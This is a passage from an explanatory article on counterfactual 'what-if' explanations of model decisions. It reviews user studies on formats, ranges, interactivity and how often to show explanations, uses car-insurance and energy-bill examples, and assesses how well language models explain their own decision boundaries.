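| Trust | The changes would bring about the wanted result | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | The changes are practical and realistic | +0.36 |
| Completeness | The explanation is sufficient | +0.17 |
| Complexity | From too simple to too complex | +0.08 |
| Consistency | The parts don't contradict each other | +0.07 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased and avoids sensitive inputs | +0.02 |
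| Understandability | The wording is clear | −0.07 |

People were most satisfied with changes that they thought someone could make and that they expected to work. For the insurer, feasibility depends on the driver's costs, and a written promise to charge 750 euros would be the most direct way to earn the driver's trust that the change will work. Without trust and feasibility, the other five qualities still accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction, and completeness became the best predictor.

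The small negative figure for understandability is hard to interpret because the ratings overlapped heavily, and the researchers had deliberately made all 30 counterfactuals easy to read, so it doesn't mean that clear wording does harm. It is also uncertain whether a more feasible suggestion would cause higher satisfaction. Each person gave all the ratings for a counterfactual together, so someone who liked it may have rated it higher on everything.

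Developers can't ask 200 people about every suggestion, so they would rather compute a score. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker and colleagues tested seven standard scores on 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only one score was significantly related to people's ratings across all 85. It measures how much closer the changed case is to training cases with the wanted result than to other cases. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, so it accounts for less than a tenth of their variation. The other six scores, including sparsity and closeness to the original case, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

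The results also differed by topic. For mushrooms, people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they tended to prefer suggestions that covered more of the inputs the model relied on. For heart disease, no score was related to the ratings. Combining the scores hardly helped, and most of the predictions made this way were worse than guessing the average rating. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could easily have missed modest relationships, but it should have detected one strong enough for a score to replace human judgement.

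None of the seven scores measures whether a person can make the change, although feasibility was one of the two best predictors of satisfaction in the other study. The researchers note that current scores leave out actionability. This may explain some of the weak correlations, but not those for mushrooms, where actionability doesn't apply. A sensible approach is to use the scores to remove obviously bad suggestions automatically and let customers judge the rest.

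### Advice that goes out of date, misses the point or invites cheating

A suggestion that passes every check can still fail if the tariff changes before the driver acts. After the rise to 3 cents per kilometre in the earlier example, the driver who cut 4,500 km pays 855 euros, one who cut six braking events instead pays 900, and one who changed nothing pays 990. Both changes still save money, but neither lowers the price to the 750 euros given in the explanation. An insurer that can't promise the price should state the date of the tariff and when the quote expires.

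A what-if explanation can also aim for a lower price to leave a margin, which may change the suggestion. To reach 720 euros through braking alone, the driver would have to stop braking hard altogether. That option scores only 16 points but isn't realistic. If the driver can't get below 2 events, the option with the lowest score combines six fewer hard-braking events with 1,500 fewer km, for 16.5 points. Reducing mileage alone would score 18 points, and using a garage would score 20.

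Other suggestions change the prediction but not the real outcome, like the earlier one about opening the utility's app every day. Past consumption, which many energy models use as an input, can cause the same problem. If a customer goes on holiday in June, the forecast for July may fall, even though the customer will be back home and using as much energy as usual. When the utility searches for changes to suggest, it should hold past consumption fixed and vary inputs that are known to affect consumption, such as the thermostat setting.

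Advice can also encourage cheating. If a phone app counts braking events, the easiest way to get from 8 to 2 may be to leave the phone at home on busy days. Understating the expected mileage takes no effort. The estimate of 2 effort points per braking event only applies to drivers who really change how they drive. The insurer can reduce cheating by suggesting changes it can verify, for instance with an odometer reading or a rental contract for a garage.

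The search can help find such loopholes. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues describe security engineers who use counterfactuals to test whether empty fields or invalid values change a model's output. For these tests, the search should allow implausible changes that would be useless as advice. If an empty mileage field lowers the premium, the insurer should correct the model before showing customers any what-if explanations.

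### Asking a language model what would change its answer

A company that uses a language model to assess applications could ask it what changes would have led to a different result. Researchers can test the reply by giving the changed application to the same model in a new conversation. The counterfactual is valid if the model now gives the intended result.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models and three simple tasks, such as predicting whether a house costs over $1.5 million based on its size and rooms. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible combinations of inputs. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

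When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without requiring the smallest change, the models usually gave valid ones that changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 always gave valid counterfactuals, but to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest working change in only 15% of cases.

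The more capable models failed for reasons other than arithmetic. Given four candidates, o3 always identified the one closest to the original. In 30 samples of another model's written reasoning, the researchers found no sign that it tried to predict its own answer to the changed input. Telling it to do so raised its share of valid answers only from 21% to 23%.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) also tested seven models in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* and found the worst results in mathematics. In one example, a model had to revise a word problem so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Most models produced a valid revision for less than 10% of the mathematics problems. The results changed a lot when the model could still see the earlier conversation during the check, and the mathematics results looked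 much better. A company should therefore test each counterfactual in a new conversation.

Larger models are better at producing counterfactuals on some tasks. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit short texts so that the model's own classification would change. For film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded in 4% of cases and the largest in 89%. On average, doubling a model's size added about 12 percentage points. Asking the models to name the decisive words first made their edits smaller and more like what humans would choose, which can make them look more convincing, but it didn't consistently make the edits more likely to change the classification.

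Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Reversing a review's verdict takes little precision, since replacing "dull" with "engaging" will do it, but finding the smallest change that works requires knowing exactly where a model's answer switches. A what-if explanation of an insurance quote needs that precision.

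Training can help models predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers changed prompts, recorded whether a model's behaviour changed, and trained models on the results. Two models became substantially better at predicting these effects on themselves, even in a kind of test that wasn't part of the training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports a more encouraging result, which is that reading a model's explanation of itself helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. But an explanation can help in this way and still be too vague to give a driver the right number of kilometres.

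The models in the 2025 tests are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact failure rates are out of date. But we don't need to rely on a model's knowledge of itself, because checking whether a counterfactual works takes little compute. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models write counterfactuals for a separate classifier and try again with feedback whenever one failed. In one test with news articles, three earlier methods changed the classifier's label in 42% to 64% of cases, while the new method with written feedback reached 90%. The new method has to stop at the first success, because further revisions can make a valid counterfactual invalid.

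The car insurer needs even less than this. It can calculate the change directly from its tariff. If it uses a language model at all, it should be only to put the result into words.

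## Choosing the form: a sentence, a range, several options or a tool to try

Once the insurer knows which changes would bring the premium down to 750 euros, it still has to decide how to present them. It could write "with 10,500 km a year you would pay 750 euros", or "you would pay 750 euros or less if you drove at most 10,500 km". It could also list three ways to save, draw a chart, or let the driver type in a mileage. Studies with real people have compared many of these forms, usually two or three at a time.

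### An exact value or a range

A driver who expects to cover between 9,000 and 10,500 km in a year wants to know whether any distance in that range is good enough. Adding "at most" before "10,500 km" tells them that it is.

With several inputs, the range becomes a box with limits for every input, and any combination inside it gives the wanted result. For this driver, "at most 12,000 km a year and at most 6 hard-braking events per 1,000 km" is such a box. The premium rises with both inputs, so the insurer only has to check the most expensive corner, where the premium is 300 + 240 + 90 + 120 = 750 euros. In a complex model, a combination in the middle of the box could miss the wanted result even if all the corners give it, and some methods for producing ranges don't rule this out.

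A box also leaves out combinations that would work. A driver with 9,000 km and 8 braking events is outside the box but pays only 720 euros. The text should therefore guarantee the price inside the limits without suggesting that everything outside them is too expensive.

The strongest evidence for ranges comes from VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024). They asked 252 Americans to imagine that a model had refused them a loan. About half saw exact values that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854, and the rest saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. Participants then answered twelve questions while they could see explanations. In four, they chose which of three changes was most likely to get a loan approved. In another four, they predicted whether a new application would succeed. In the last four, they picked the detail of an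 approved application that, if changed slightly, was most likely to lead to refusal.

People who saw ranges got 9.24 answers right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw exact values. Guessing would have earned roughly 4 to 5 points, based on the number of possible answers, so the exact values helped very little. People who saw ranges also felt they understood the system better, were more satisfied, and trusted its decisions more.

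Participants' written comments help explain the difference. Of the 125 people shown exact values, 45 judged an application by how close it was to those values. This is unreliable because a model can refuse an application that is very close to an approved one and accept another that is further away. Of the 127 people shown ranges, 59 checked whether each number fell inside its range, and 42 mentioned something like "wiggle room".

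The questions were easier to answer from a range, though, because a range usually shows whether a given application would succeed and a single approved example usually doesn't. Much of the gap therefore reflects how much information people had rather than how well they absorbed it. The result is just as useful to the insurer, since customers might ask the same kind of question, such as "would 11,000 km be enough?"

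On a different task, the advantage was much smaller. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's predictions. Each of the other groups also saw either feature-importance scores, an exact counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000 euros.

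The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations.
2. For another 20 houses, they had to estimate both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing either. The groups did about equally well.
3. For 30 houses, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations, but only when they had all the information about the house. When three of the ten details were hidden, the difference disappeared.

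Röber and colleagues' data don't support their claim that the results clearly show ranges to be superior to the other explanations. In the first part, ranges reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations compared with no explanation, and exact counterfactuals reduced them by about 0.12. The first reduction is statistically significant and the second narrowly isn't, but they are very close in size, and the researchers found no significant differences between the types of explanation.

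The third part measured trust by what people did, which is better than asking them. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was often sensible. But the AI was equally good for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether ranges would also make people trust a bad model.

The two studies are compatible if ranges mainly help people check a particular case against a target, which the loan questions required but the house-price task didn't. A limit such as "at most 10,500 km" is therefore a good default for an insurance quote. Because each kilometre costs the same under this tariff, the insurer could also state the saving per 1,000 km, which works for any target. A single rate wouldn't work for a model in which the effect of a change depends on the starting value.

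### Numbers and categories

Parking is a category with two values, street or garage, while mileage is a number with thousands of possible values. Most methods for finding counterfactuals treat categories and numbers in much the same way. In the drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues, the explanations included two categories (gender and whether the person had a full stomach) and three numbers (units of alcohol, body weight and duration of drinking).

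Participants judged 40 cases with feedback, then 40 new cases without it. From the first set to the second, they became more accurate on the two categories but not on the three numbers. The pattern was the same whether they saw counterfactuals, "because" sentences or bare descriptions, so the improvement reflects learning from examples in general rather than a benefit of any type of explanation.

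The advantage of categories was also less consistent than the researchers' summary implies. In the first set, people did better on gender than on everything else, but no better on stomach fullness than on the numerical inputs. In the second, they did better on stomach fullness than on weight and duration, but the difference between stomach fullness and units of alcohol wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of different values an input has may matter more than whether it is a category. In their materials, duration had 60 different values and gender had two.

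An insurer could replace numbers with categories, for example by calling 8 braking events "high" and 4 to 7 "medium". "With medium braking you would pay less" is easy to remember, but the saving could range from 15 euros for 7 events to 60 euros for 4. A driver trying to reach 750 euros needs the number. A reasonable compromise is to use a category where the tariff has one, such as the garage, and rounded numbers elsewhere, provided the price is correct for the rounded number.

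The same experiment compared counterfactuals with "because" sentences. It gave different answers for what people learned and what they liked:

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal: "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
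| Description: "John is over the limit" | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The only significant difference in accuracy was between counterfactuals and bare descriptions. Counterfactuals led to about two more correct answers out of 40, where guessing would get about 20 right. The only significant difference in satisfaction and trust was between counterfactuals and causal explanations ("because" sentences). People preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations but did not learn significantly more from them.

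The "because" sentences got low ratings here, although people in the smart-building study liked their language much better. A likely reason is that a sentence giving four units of alcohol as the cause, without mentioning weight or time, adds little to the data already on the screen, while the counterfactual adds a second value and its result. An insurer that writes "you pay 840 euros because you drive 15,000 km" would make the same mistake.

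### One suggestion or several

In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) used an invented loan application to test whether it is better to show one counterfactual or several. They were concerned that several examples might confuse people with no knowledge of AI or lending by giving them too much information, so they designed an interface that helps people compare the examples. People who saw several counterfactuals understood the system better and were more satisfied than people who saw one.

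As expected, people learn more from several examples than from one, since several contain more information. The extra information didn't overwhelm them. But this applies to examples that are easy to compare, and may not hold for a paragraph with three "if" clauses in a row.

For the 840-euro quote, the insurer could write:

| Choose one | Your new premium |
|---|---|
| Drive 10,500 km a year or less | 750 euros or less |
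| Brake hard 2 times per 1,000 km or less | 750 euros or less |
| Park in a garage | 720 euros |

Without the words "choose one", a driver could think that all three changes are necessary and give up. The insurer should also note in the list when savings add up. In this tariff, a garage and 4,500 fewer km together lower the premium to 630 euros. In many models, though, the effect of one change depends on the others, so the insurer would have to calculate the combination separately.

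### Sentence, table or chart

VanNostrand and colleagues also varied the format of their explanations. A third of participants saw a table with current and suggested values side by side. Another third read sentences with the same numbers, and the rest saw a number line for each input, with dots for exact values or shaded bars for ranges. All three formats used the same colours.

People understood sentences, tables and number lines about equally well. The twelve questions took them 8.2 minutes on average with sentences, 7.0 with tables and 6.0 with number lines. Only the difference between sentences and number lines, about 11 seconds per question, was significant. People probably took longer with sentences because they had to reread them to find the numbers they needed.

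These sentences covered four inputs, including the ones that didn't have to change. A sentence seems fine for a single suggestion, such as "With 4,500 fewer km a year you would pay 750 euros". It contains one change and one result, and a chart would hardly be faster to read. For three or more inputs, a table or chart saves readers some effort, which matters most for people who aren't very motivated to read an explanation.

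The larger problem in this study, which no layout could solve, was that some of the suggested changes were counterintuitive, such as asking for a larger loan to get approval. Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why the explanation suggested those values. Several wanted a reason, and a few wondered whether the lender was "predatory" or "sketchy", so an explanation that makes clear what to change can still leave people suspicious of the company.

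One remedy is to add a short reason to any suggestion that might look strange. If the insurer offered a lower price to people who drive slightly more, it could explain that drivers with very little practice have more accidents, as long as that is the real reason. If the insurer can't think of a reason, it should check the model before showing the suggestion.

### A better result or a worse one

An upward counterfactual ("with 4,500 fewer km you would pay 750 euros") and a downward one ("with 5,000 more km you would pay 940 euros") contain the same information about the price of a kilometre. If people only wanted to learn that price, it shouldn't matter much which one they see.

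Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, tested this with the same alien-feeding game as in their earlier experiment on close and plausible suggestions. Players saw a choice that would have worked better, one that would have worked worse, both, or only their own past choices. They analysed the games of 158 players.

Players who saw only upward counterfactuals did best. They were ahead of players without explanations from the fourth of the 12 rounds, ahead of players who saw only downward counterfactuals from the seventh, and ahead of players who saw both kinds from the eighth. Players who saw only downward counterfactuals did no better than players without explanations, and players who saw both kinds eventually did better than either of those groups.

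Kuhl and colleagues explain this with regulatory fit, the idea that people are more motivated by information that matches their goal. Players wanted their aliens to multiply, and upward counterfactuals described how to achieve that. A simpler explanation is that players could copy an upward suggestion in the next round, while a downward one only identified one of many choices to avoid. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference may not matter to a company, because customers can follow an upward suggestion too.

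The evidence on what players understood is weaker. After the game, they had to name which plants mattered and which didn't. The upward group scored 6.6 out of 10, the group with both kinds 6.0 and the downward group 5.2. The difference between the upward and downward groups was significant. But players without any explanation scored 6.7, possibly because many answered "I don't know" and were excluded from this part of the analysis. The groups rated the feedback about equally, despite the large differences in performance.

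Downward counterfactuals may still be useful as warnings. Kuhl and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people decided whether they would drive after drinking or handle an unknown chemical. Participants' decisions matched the model's predictions better after explanations that described a worse outcome. This finding was incidental, but it makes sense because the goal was to avoid harm. Players in the alien game faced no harm themselves when their imaginary aliens starved, so the game may have underestimated the value of a warning.

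The insurer should normally show how the driver could pay less. A sentence about what would raise the price is more useful when the driver is about to lose a good one, for example when someone who declared 12,000 km a year has already driven 11,000 by September.

### Letting people try changes themselves

With a what-if tool, the driver picks the change. Someone with a new job closer to home can enter 11,800 km and see a premium of 776 euros, which a fixed sentence about 10,500 km doesn't give. But the tool is less convenient for finding out how to reach 750 euros. The driver might try 12,000 km (780 euros), then 10,000 (740), then 10,500, and a second input would add many more combinations.

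An interface can also give people more limited control, by letting them browse prices that the company has calculated in advance or set limits and search for a suggestion within them. Most of the recent experiments tested these more limited forms, so their results apply only partly to a tool where people enter their own values.

The closest example to our insurer is a prototype from researchers at the insurance company AXA and several French universities. In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022), 80 people aged 18 to 35 advised a fictional customer, Marianne, who wanted to insure a car that she and her 21-year-old daughter drive. Every version of the prototype showed a card for each input, with the amount it added to or took off the price.

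Two of the four versions let people explore by sorting the cards, for instance to see first what Marianne could change, and by opening a page of example prices for each input. In one example, a customer who pays 187.22 euros would pay 143.91 with a Citroën Saxo and 236.81 with a Mercedes. Two versions had background text about how the insurer calculates prices and why each input matters, along with a card explaining that gender doesn't affect the price. One version had both the exploration features and the background information.

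| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards with exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Cards with background text | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards with both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Interactive exploration made people more satisfied but didn't improve their understanding. A few well-written sentences of background increased satisfaction even more and may have improved understanding slightly, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Such text is also much cheaper to produce than interactive features.

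The test wasn't entirely fair to the example prices. They showed what Marianne would pay with a different car, but the questions were about which inputs affected her price, whether they raised or lowered it, and whether they would affect someone else's price in the same way. The interface also warned that the example prices weren't accurate, because changing the car's model would change its other details too. A real quote tool would have to calculate the actual price for each car.

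An earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019) had the opposite result. People who could interact with a model of student applications understood it better but weren't more satisfied. The AXA researchers suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any company willing to explain itself makes a good impression. That could explain why satisfaction was higher in their study, but not why understanding didn't improve.

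### Control or just more information?

A more basic problem with comparisons between fixed and interactive explanations is that the interactive group usually sees more examples. Suppose the insurer shows one group of customers the sentence about 10,500 km and gives another group a slider, which they use to see the prices for five mileages. When both groups then guess the premium for 12,000 km and 5 braking events, the slider group does better. Choosing the values may have made them think harder, but they might have learned just as much from a printed list of the same five prices.

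The difference matters for design because a list is easier to build and use. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate control from information. They gave 64 students from technical subjects half an hour to work out how a model classified cases with five inputs. The inputs were called only A to E, so students couldn't rely on what they already knew. Only A, B and C affected the result.

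All the students could select any of ten cases and generate ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. The three groups differed only in how the search settings were chosen. These settings determined how likely each input was to change and whether it could change at all. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that the computer picked at random each time, and the third chose the settings with sliders.

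| Average per person | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus sets generated | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| "I understand how the algorithm works" (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand (higher is harder) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

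Students with sliders explored about twice as much as students with fixed settings and found the task harder and more frustrating. They didn't understand the model any better, felt that they understood it less, and weren't significantly more satisfied. They also excluded inputs from the search more than twice as often as the random settings did. Kölmel and colleagues think the students did this to make the task manageable.

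All groups had access to equivalent information, but students with sliders generated more of it and so saw more. If anything, this makes the lack of improvement more striking. But all groups did well on the test, which left little room for improvement, and with about 21 people per group, only a large difference would have shown up. The sliders also changed how the computer searched. A slider that makes an input "less likely to change" is harder to understand than a box where a driver enters a mileage and sees a price, so this experiment is a warning against complicated controls more than against what-if tools in general.

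In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) let people set limits for the suggestions. In another version of the alien game, players chose a range of leaves for each plant, and a program looked for a healthier diet. Two groups could ask for suggestions after an unsuccessful attempt, and a control group got none. One group's suggestions came from DiCE, which favours diverse sets. The other's came from UFCE, a newer method that looks for small changes to the inputs a user is willing to change. Some of the study's researchers also developed UFCE.

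The analysis covered 70 of the 101 participants. Both groups with suggestions scored higher in the game than the control group and were better at naming the plants that mattered. Players with UFCE scored higher than players with DiCE, but the two groups were about equally good at identifying the plants. UFCE players also found the suggestions more actionable and felt more confident and safer relying on them. The groups didn't differ significantly on most of the other questions about satisfaction and trust, and the control group trusted the system's predictions about as much as the groups with suggestions did.

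This study shows that suggestions helped people in this game and that one search method worked better than another. Kölmel and colleagues cite it as evidence that counterfactuals work better when users give feedback, but it doesn't show this, because the players in both groups entered their limits in the same way. Testing whether the limits helped would have required another group whose suggestions ignored them. The groups were also small, and the researchers excluded 10 of 36 DiCE players but only 3 of 23 UFCE players, mostly for failing an attention check.

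It still makes sense for the insurer to ask about limits, because this can rule out suggestions that the driver would never follow. A driver who can give up at most 3,000 km would save 60 euros that way, and the system could add that two fewer braking events per 1,000 km would save the other 30. However, there is no good evidence that choosing teaches people more.

Kölmel and colleagues recommend controls with sensible defaults and a clear purpose, and examples that point people to something worth trying. For example, the quote page could show the sentence about 10,500 km first, with a "try another mileage" button underneath. The tool would open with 10,500 km filled in and would change only the mileage unless the driver asked to change other details. Drivers who only want to know how to save money could ignore the tool, and those with other plans could use it to check them.

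### Which form suits which purpose

| Purpose | Form | Example for the 840-euro quote | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a plan reaches a target | Range | "At most 10,500 km: 750 euros or less" | **Single study** with a clear advantage over exact values (VanNostrand and colleagues); no clear advantage in another task (Röber and colleagues) |
| Show how an input affects the result | Counterfactual, not just the result | "With 10,500 km instead of 15,000 you would pay 750 euros" | **Single study** here, with a small gain (Warren and colleagues) |
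| Make a rule easy to learn | Inputs with few values | "In a garage: 720 euros" | **Single study**; the benefit didn't depend on the explanation (Warren and colleagues) |
| Choose between ways to improve | Several options that are easy to compare | Mileage, braking or garage, with a price for each | **Single study**, about loans (Bove and colleagues, 2023) |
| Take in several inputs quickly | Chart, or possibly a table | Current and suggested values side by side | **Single study**; faster than text but no better understood (VanNostrand and colleagues) |
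| Get a better result | Upward counterfactual | "With 4,500 fewer km: 750 euros" | **Single study** comparing directions, in a game (Kuhl and colleagues) |
| Avoid losing a good result | Downward counterfactual | "With 5,000 more km: 940 euros" | Indirect: an incidental finding and the questions people chose about a low heart-disease risk |
| Make a suggestion or price seem reasonable | Short background text | Why mileage affects the price | **Single study**; higher satisfaction, possibly better understanding (Bove and colleagues, 2022) |
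| Test one's own plan | What-if tool | Enter 11,800 km and see 776 euros | Mixed for understanding; no proven benefit from control itself |
| Get a suggestion within personal limits | Limits first, then a counterfactual | "I can give up at most 3,000 km" | **Single study**, which didn't test the limits separately (Suffian and colleagues) |

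## How often to show them

An insurer could show "with 4,500 fewer km a year you would pay 750 euros" once on the quote page, in every monthly statement, or whenever the driver opens the app. A utility that updates its bill forecast every night could explain the forecast 365 times a year.

No researcher seems to have varied how often people see what-if explanations, or asked people how often they want them. The evidence on frequency is about AI explanations in general, so applying it to what-if explanations is an extrapolation.

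Dairy farmers who tried out a model that predicts udder infections often saw the same prediction for several similar cows, but the what-if explanations could use different thresholds. One cow would have stayed healthy with a cell count of 19 and the next with a count of 74, although a threshold of 54 would have worked for both. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tested whether shared thresholds help people learn, but did not vary the number of explanations. Their 207 participants guessed whether 40 people earned over $50,000 a year, and after each guess saw the model's answer with a what-if explanation. Some participants saw explanations that used the same target for similar people, such as 50 hours of work a week, while others saw targets that varied.

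On 40 new cases without explanations, people who had seen shared targets got 83.9% right and people who had seen varying targets got 81.6%, which is not a significant difference. A third group, which had also read that the person belonged to a group of similar people, got 83.2%. Everyone saw 40 what-if explanations, so the study can't show whether ten would have been enough. The researchers looked for psychological research on repeated explanations of this kind and found none. An insurer that repeats its suggestion can at least keep the target at 10,500 km, which is easier to remember than 10,430 km one month and 10,610 km the next.

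People don't seem to ask for repeated what-if explanations either. For *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior* (2018), Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues took 14 people through five scenarios with a paper model of a heating app. Participants got involved when they were too cold or too warm, or when the system did something unexpected. They expected the system to notify them of its decisions, but nobody in this study or in a later one with 60 people asked for what-if explanations. Few of them had probably seen one in a heating app, so this is weak evidence that they wouldn't use one.

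### How often people want or open an explanation

Estimates of how often people want explanations differ by a factor of ten. In *Are Explanations Always Important?* (2012), Bunt, Lount and Lauzon asked 14 people to keep a two-week diary about everyday software that adapts to its users. Participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of entries. The researchers also interviewed 21 people, who tended to feel that the effort of looking at an explanation outweighed the likely benefit.

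*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) reports a much higher figure from a tutoring program. The program teaches an algorithm for solving puzzles with constraints, tracks how students use it, and gives hints such as "use the reset button less". Each hint had a button that opened an explanation of why the student had received it. Of the 30 students who had this button and received at least one hint, 24 used it, and they opened the explanation for 75% of their hints on average. Including the six who never opened one, the average was 60%.

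The same laboratory later repeated the procedure with students who score low on both need for cognition (how much a person enjoys mental effort) and conscientiousness. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, report that only 7 of 16 such students ever opened an explanation with the original button.

| Study | Situation | How often people wanted or opened an explanation |
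|---|---|---|
| Bunt and colleagues | Everyday software, two-week diary, 14 people | Wanted one in 7% of entries |
| Conati and colleagues, pilot | Tutoring program, 9 students | Pressed "explain hint" for 51% of hints, sometimes only to answer that they wanted no explanation |
| Conati and colleagues, main study | Tutoring program, 30 students | 60% of hints on average, or 75% among the 24 who opened any |
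| Bahel and colleagues | Same program, 16 students low on both traits | 44% of students opened at least one |

Part of the gap comes from the stakes. A poor suggestion from everyday software usually wastes only a few seconds, while a hint from a tutoring program implies that the student is doing something wrong, and these students had a test coming. The setting matters too. Conati and colleagues paid students $30 to spend up to three hours in a laboratory, where an experimenter had just shown them the button, while the people who kept diaries were going about their daily lives.

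Novelty probably contributed as well. Students received only 2.6 hints on average, and those who opened explanations all started with the first or second hint, so the session ended before most of them could get tired of the explanations. The two studies also differed in what they measured. One measured whether people wanted an explanation, and the other measured whether they clicked on one that was already there. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

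An annual insurance quote is more like the tutoring program, because it involves real money and people rarely see one. A forecast that someone checks every morning is closer to the everyday software in the diaries. The insurer should therefore expect a fair number of customers to open an explanation of a new quote, and the utility should expect few people to want the forecast explained on an ordinary day.

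### Always visible or only sometimes

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a literature review, found that explanations usually appeared automatically with the decision, including in studies about finance. Participants in such studies typically see only a handful of decisions, so most research has not had to deal with constant explanations becoming a nuisance.

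Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, compared a permanent explanation with one that appeared only when it seemed necessary. Their 44 participants watched 30-second videos filmed from the wearer's point of view and imagined that they were the person in the video. A simulated smartwatch on the same computer screen then recommended a next step, such as opening an app, and participants accepted or dismissed it. Each person tried four versions for ten videos each:

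- no explanation
- a short text that was always visible
- four icons with labels, always visible, for the person's goal, activity, location and the object they were using
- the same icons, but visible automatically only when the AI had low confidence in its recommendation, and otherwise hidden behind a button

People accepted about 6 percentage points more of the recommendations with permanent icons than with the adaptive version, and rated their satisfaction with the recommendations 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale. The two versions did not differ significantly in trust, in how well people felt they understood the AI, or in overall preference.

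This result counts slightly against adaptive display, but the study's design explains some of it. Hiding the icons added a tap for anyone who wanted to see them, and 30 participants complained about the effort. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of showing fewer explanations from the effect of the button. The AI's confidence also triggered the display, and that confidence may have little to do with when a person is puzzled. A higher acceptance rate is good only if the recommendations are good, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the icons created superficial trust.

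In interviews, 28 participants wanted more control over the length of explanations and liked being able to switch them on and off. Some suggested showing explanations for unfamiliar tasks and showing them less often for familiar ones. The researchers expect that people outside a laboratory would spend less time on each decision and that their preferences might change.

Adaptive display can also leave people waiting for help that doesn't appear. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) studied an AI assistant that offers help with questions without being asked. Sixteen participants described mismatches between when they expected help and when it appeared. One felt more stressed when help was rare, and relaxed when they knew the AI would help anyway. The assistant helped with a task rather than explaining a prediction or offer, but a driver who saw a savings tip last month and can't find it today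 may be just as annoyed. An insurer that shows the tip only sometimes should always keep a button for it in the same place.

The problem with always showing explanations is that people stop reading them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and chose again. They spent much less time on the explanation when the AI agreed with their first choice, and many failed tests of whether they had paid attention to it. The researchers concluded that people probably don't read explanations closely when the task is easy and the suggestion is unsurprising. Surprise is one reason people want an explanation, so a company that always shows one should not assume that customers have read it.

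### Before or after the result

A company can also show an explanation twice for the same decision. Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024), in *When to Explain?*, gave 303 people an explanation before they used an AI system, afterwards, or both. The system was biased for some people and unbiased for others. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and explanations afterwards when it wasn't. People who got both felt best able to judge how far to trust the system, whether or not it was biased, despite concerns that the content was redundant.

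This finding is about perceived value, and people can feel able to judge a system without judging it correctly. But it suggests that a second explanation is more acceptable when it serves a different purpose from the first. A counterfactual can't come before the result, because it describes how the result could have been different. The insurer could instead write "each 1,000 km adds 20 euros" next to the mileage box, and give the counterfactual with the finished quote. The first explanation helps the driver fill in the form carefully, and the second helps them decide what to do about the price.

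### People who never ask

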